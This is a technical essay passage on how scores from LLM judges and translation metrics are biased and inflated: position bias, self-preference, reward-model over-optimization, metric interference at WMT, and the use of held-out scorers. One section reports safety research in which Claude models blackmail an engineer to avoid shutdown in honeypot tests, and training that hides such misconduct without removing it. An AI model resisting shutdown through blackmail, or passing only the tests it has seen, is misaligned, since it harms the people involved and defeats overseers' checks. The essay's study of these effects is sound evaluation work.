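Showing every pair in both orders prevents the bias from favoring one system, but it pulls win rates toward 50%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. If that happens for 40% of pairs and a system wins 80% of the rest, its overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. Verdicts that flip when the order changes also contain little information, so it makes sense to count them as ties. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that they matched the reference only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with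 60–69% for stable verdicts.

### Self-preference

A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these explanations by looking at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. If the judge still picks its own answer 40% of the time, and picks an equally bad answer from a similar model 35% of the time, its self-preference is the difference, 5 points.

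Such controls can make the bias disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges seemed to favor their own work, but the difference came from the quality of that work and from two judges that gave inflated ratings. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that adjust for quality and still find that judges prefer models from their own family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that response style and the judge's later training influence the bias, so a judge might favor any model that writes as it does. A judge from an uninvolved company is therefore a sensible choice, but it can still be biased, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was toward Anthropic's chatbots.

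### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes scores from a judge or reward model should give its exact version, the full prompt and the settings, including whether reasoning was on. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off for several models, so their results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. They also warn that providers sometimes update models without notice, so the test date is worth stating too.

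Evaluators should also report how well the scorer agrees with people on the task being evaluated. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. They recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judge and the human label match, and p_e is the share that would match by luck alone.

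Their own figures show why a report has to explain how it treats ties. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to a chance agreement of about one third, but 84.9% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.77. A better explanation is that the 84.9% leaves out every pair that people called a tie. If the kappa includes those pairs, it implies an agreement of about 67%.

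Win rates also depend on how ties and inconsistent verdicts are counted. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It names the same winner twice for 60 pairs, opposite winners for 15, a tie both times for 10, and a tie only once for 15. If system X wins 36 of the 60 pairs with a consistent winner, its win rate is 60% if the other 40 pairs are dropped and 56% if each of them counts as half a win. A reader who has these counts can calculate either figure.

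Finally, the report needs a confidence interval and a statement of what it covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) lists the test prompts, repeated runs of the judge and the human labels used for calibration as separate sources of error. It also asks authors to state whether they have corrected the scores. For right-or-wrong verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction based on the judge's error rates:

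corrected share = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ the share of right answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and 60% of a system's answers are right, the judge accepts 66%, and the formula recovers the 60%. When the judge is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in p become huge.

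The judge's error rates, like calibration curves, need checking for each new system. If the judge rejects only 60% of another system's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more confident, it accepts 70% of that system's answers overall. Correcting that 70% with the first system's error rates gives 67%, so the second system appears to lead by 7 points when it is no better. Authors should also disclose whether the same judge, or a related one, supplied rewards during training.

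## Keeping the training score and the test score apart

That disclosure matters because a scorer usually overrates a system that it helped to train, even if its scores were accurate before the training. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The simplest form of the effect involves no training, only using the scorer to choose among several outputs.

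### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an output's true quality is equally likely to be 60 or 80, and the scorer adds a random error that is equally likely to be −10 or +10. A score of 50 then means a quality of 60, and a score of 90 means a quality of 80. A score of 70 could come from either quality, so the average quality of outputs with that score is 70. Over all outputs, the average score and the average quality are both 70, so the scorer has no overall bias.

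Now the scorer picks the best of four outputs. The chance that at least one of them scores 90 is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%, and otherwise the top score is nearly always 70. The winner's score averages 83.6, but its true quality averages 76.8. Selection has raised quality by 6.8 points and the score by 13.6, so half of the apparent gain is error. This happens because a positive error raises an output's score, so picking the highest score favors outputs with positive errors.

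Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. If quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

expected quality = μ + (score − μ) × V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where μ is the average quality, V_q the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the errors. With both variances at 100, as in the example, an output that scores 90 has an expected quality of 80. If the typical error were 5 points instead of 10, the expected quality would be 86.

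A second scorer with independent errors would give the winners the correct average, 76.8. This is the basic argument for a held-out scorer, one that plays no part in training or selection.

In this formula, expected quality always rises with the score, so more selection never lowers expected quality. True quality can fall only if the scorer greatly overrates some rare outputs. Suppose 1 output in 100 resembles the hotel review that BLEURT overrated and has a true quality of 20 but a score of 100, while the rest are as before.

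| Number of candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 74.6 |
| 16 | 91.3 | 71.0 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 candidates, the pool contains at least one of these outputs 63% of the time, and whenever it does, one of them gets the highest score. The score keeps rising as candidates are added, so a developer who watches only the score has no reason to stop at four.

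### Over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" scorer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimized a policy against each smaller model by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

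They describe the gold score with two fitted curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Then

- for best-of-N, gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the initial gain and β the strength of the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.0 for about 150 and 0.66 for 60,000. The last 59,850 candidates would cancel nearly all the benefit of going beyond four.

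The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not improve the gold score at any distance from that point, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

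The gold scorer is the main weakness of the experiment. It has the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it labeled data for, and it labeled without random errors. People are less consistent, and they may disagree with a reward model in ways that another reward model would not. With human judgments, the two scores could diverge sooner.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up a question that the earlier work had left open, namely how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In a simplified model, they prove that the improvement in true reward cannot exceed

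σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the allowed divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and the best of that many normally distributed values lies only about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average. Raising pM from a thousand to a million therefore lifts the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

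In practice, the allowed divergence can grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it can increase by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly ln N − 1, so the number of candidates can grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The close fit is a little surprising because the theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalize. The gold scorer was again a model, so the study doesn't show how soon human judgments would diverge from the reward.

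### Metric interference

Translation developers often use the same metric to improve a system and to report the improvement. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the resulting distortion metric interference. They had a 7-billion-parameter translation model generate 20 candidates for each English sentence, then picked one by minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method uses a metric to score each candidate against the others, as if they were references, and picks the one with the highest average score. The table shows the results for translation into Chinese.

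| Candidate picked by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

COMET, BLEURT and chrF scores were each highest for the translations selected with that metric. According to earlier research cited by Pombal and colleagues, a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. We can't rely on that rule when COMET was used to select the translations, so the higher COMET score doesn't show that they improved. The drop of 3.48 in chrF doesn't prove that they got worse, because a good paraphrase also lowers chrF.

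The distortion was strongest in the roughly 33% of translations for which COMET rose while chrF fell. For about 63%, the two metrics still agreed on whether selection had helped.

Using a metric to choose training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. On each of the three, the model trained on data chosen by that metric scored best, but filtering also improved scores on most of the other metrics. With CometKiwi as the filter, even chrF rose, from 24.36 to 26.57.

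### Why a related metric is distorted too

The usual remedy is to report a metric that played no part in tuning. This works only if the two metrics make different errors, and most learned translation metrics have similar designs and training data. COMET's and BLEURT's scores for single translations had a correlation of 0.75. Part of that is legitimate, since both follow quality to some extent. But suppose each has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. Independent errors would then give a correlation of only 0.6² = 0.36 between them. To reach 0.75, the errors themselves must have a correlation ρ that satisfies

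0.75 = 0.36 + 0.64ρ,

which gives ρ ≈ 0.6. If selection by COMET inflates the COMET score by one standard deviation of its errors, it then inflates the BLEURT score by about 0.6 standard deviations of BLEURT's errors. Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same way as selecting with COMET, though less strongly. COMET's scores were also distorted when the researchers compared them with human ratings instead of chrF.

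Their correction, MintAdjust, replaces the inflated COMET score with a predicted one. It learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations that were selected without using any metric. For example, translations with certain chrF and MetricX scores might usually get a COMET score of 87.3. If a translation picked by COMET has the same chrF and MetricX scores but a COMET score of 88.4, MintAdjust lowers the COMET score to 87.3. This removes only the errors that COMET does not share with the other metrics.

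The researchers tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 contest, which included a system that used COMET to pick its translations. That system came first in every pair by the automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The table shows how well each scorer ranked it against the other systems. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy, on which a useless metric gets about 0.5.

| Scorer | Against all systems | Against the strongest systems |
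|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction barely helped. Although COMET had picked the translations, switching from COMET to MetricX or xCOMET would not have helped either. Using chrF, the metric least like COMET, would have been much worse, so a scorer has to be reasonably accurate as well as independent.

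The best of 18 versions of MintAdjust reached 0.866, which is probably too optimistic because picking the highest result on the same test also selects for errors that raise the score.

### A contest with and without people

A much larger example comes from the 2025 WMT contest, whose organizers published an automatic ranking called AutoRank before the human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For most language pairs, AutoRank combined two LLM judges with three learned metrics: MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. The best system in each language pair gets a 1, and higher numbers are worse. The organizers warned that some teams had tuned their systems on these metrics.

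Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using scores from a larger version of XCOMET and an LLM judge as rewards. The judge used the same method as AutoRank's judge but a different model, DeepSeek-V3. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the human scores, which here run from 0 to 100, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

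| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system that AutoRank overrated. Human raters put it ahead of Gemini in Chinese, and it won 10 language pairs among the small open models. In Japanese, however, raters scored the human translation and six other systems higher.

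AutoRank's component scores offer a clue to the cause. For Czech, the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini at 91.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT at 89.4, the same order as in the human evaluation. All three learned metrics reversed that order, including MetricX and CometKiwi, which Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had not used as rewards. This would be expected if training on XCOMET also inflates scores from related metrics. But the learned metrics might also underrate Gemini for reasons unrelated to how any system was tuned. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the rewards may explain the discrepancy, and they note similar shifts for other systems, some of which also used metrics in training or selection.

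The Egyptian Arabic result has a partly separate cause, since many systems wrote standard Arabic instead and most learned metrics cannot detect this. Several other systems also had human scores below 5.

Inflated scores can hurt other teams as well. The organizers used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, and the remaining systems kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system tuned on the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

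For 2026, WMT planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people evaluate every submission except obviously broken ones. This removes the incentive to tune for AutoRank, but it also means the comparison can't be repeated. Developers still choose their own scorers when they publish results. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere tested its model on the WMT 2026 texts, which came out after the model was finished, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It avoided xCOMET and MetricX because their scores no longer agreed well with human ratings. Using new texts ensures that the model has not trained on the test, but interference is still possible if the judge or a closely related model also supplied training data.

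Developers need to take similar care when they evaluate their models with their own metric, as Tencent does with TransRubric in *Hy-MT3*. TransRubric's scores agree closely with human judgments across the WMT 2026 systems, which is good evidence that it is accurate in general. But an average over many systems gives little evidence of whether it scores Tencent's own systems fairly.

### Training on cases like the test

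A test can also lose its value if its examples are too narrow, even when the scoring is accurate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from Anthropic's AI safety research, which tests Claude models with "honeypots", fictional situations in which the model could reach a goal through serious misconduct. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests.

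The researchers generated similar situations and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well.

| Training data | Misbehavior on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar situations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | 1% |

The last version would have looked almost completely safe on the honeypot tests alone. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

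In another dataset, of only 3 million tokens, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This is very different from the honeypot tests, where Claude itself has to act. Training on this dataset improved the honeypot results about as much as training on the 85 million tokens did, and it also improved the results of a separate audit. The researchers had compared many datasets on the honeypots, so the best one's result there may be slightly too good. Its audit result is stronger evidence because the audit was much less like the tests that guided their work.

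Goodhart's law applies here even though the scoring was correct. The model had stopped blackmailing people in the situations the honeypot tests covered. But the training made the test results weaker evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

### Using a held-out scorer

A developer who wants to train against a scorer and still measure the result can proceed as follows.

1. Before training, reserve a second scorer with a different base model, different training data and preferably a different design. If the reward is a metric trained on human ratings, an LLM judge from an unrelated company is a reasonable choice. The developer should also check that neither scorer supplied training data for the other.
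2. Collect a few hundred outputs with human ratings and subtract the human rating from each scorer's score, with all of them on the same scale. The remaining errors of the two scorers should have a low correlation. The correlation between the scores themselves is less informative, because two accurate scorers should agree.
3. Reserve a fixed set of prompts, and score the policy's outputs on them with both scorers at regular intervals.
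4. Stop when the reward keeps rising but the held-out score levels off or falls, and return to the last version that improved on both.
5. Have people compare the starting model with the chosen version on a random sample of new prompts, without knowing which is which.

Suppose both scorers use a scale from 0 to 1 and give these averages on 500 prompts.

| Training step | Reward | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
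| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

If the change in the held-out score from one check to the next has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 500 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.2/√500 ≈ 0.009. The drop of 0.03 after step 300 is more than three times that, so it is probably not chance. The developer should go back to step 200, but should first read some of the outputs on which the two scorers disagree most, because the held-out scorer may be the one that is wrong, as chrF is when it penalizes good paraphrases.

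Simple checks, such as the share of outputs in the wrong language, belong in the same table.

*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to translate social media posts with the researchers' own judge as the reward, then testing it with two held-out judges. The share of low-quality translations fell from 25.6% to 4.9% as rated by GLM-5, and from 30.6% to 7.4% as rated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two judges differ in strictness, but their ratings show similar improvements, so the gain is unlikely to exist only in the reward. But both are language models and could both be biased toward a certain style. The TranslateGemma team addressed that risk by using professional translators as well as COMET-22 in its check.

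Human ratings come last because a held-out scorer gradually loses its independence. A developer who tries 20 training recipes and keeps the one with the highest held-out score has also selected for that scorer's errors. If all 20 recipes were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 0.009, the winner's score would be about 0.017 too high. Consistent biases are a bigger danger, since the chosen recipe may have won only because it matches them. New human ratings avoid both problems if nobody has used them to make decisions during development. The held-out scorer can still be used, through prediction-powered evaluation, to make an estimate from a small sample of human ratings more precise.

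### Should the best scorer stay out of training?

If a developer reserves a scorer for testing, the policy has to learn from another one, which may be worse. In the medical experiment with rubrics, for example, the more accurate judge also produced the better policy, so reserving that judge for testing would have made the test more accurate but the policy worse.

If people will make the final check, the scorer that best ranks answers to the same prompt should usually supply the training reward. The held-out scorer only has to compare a few versions of one system over hundreds of prompts, so it can be less accurate as long as its errors differ from those of the reward scorer. If no people will check the results, the best scorer is more valuable as the test, since nothing else would reveal a failure.

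Keeping test data and scorers out of training matters more for safety tests than for translation tests. Readers will eventually notice a poor translation, but a model that behaves well only in familiar tests may show no sign of a problem before it does harm.

If many laboratories use a public metric such as XCOMET to compare their systems, a laboratory that trains on it benefits but makes the comparison less reliable for everyone. Contest organizers could wait until teams have submitted their translations before announcing the metrics, but teams could still guess which family of metrics to tune for.

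Gehrmann argues that research on metrics and research on reward models should share methods but remain separate fields, partly because of Goodhart's law. He says that neither kind of scorer can replace the other, and that a full merger could create a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimizes. He also wants evaluation researchers to replace old metrics sooner. That would make it easier to stop using a metric for testing and start using it as a reward, provided the new test metric does not share its errors.

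The argument against merging is sound, but keeping the two fields separate doesn't guarantee that their scorers are independent. Gehrmann wants both fields to follow the same best practices, which tend to favor the same few base models and datasets. A metric and a reward model built from the same model on the same ratings will share many errors, even if different communities publish them. The fields can safely share rating procedures, statistical tests and challenge sets. To keep the training data separate, a team with 50,000 human ratings could train the reward model on half of them and the metric on the other half, starting from two different base models. Each scorer would probably be slightly less accurate than one trained on all the ratings, and any bias common to all the raters would remain in both.
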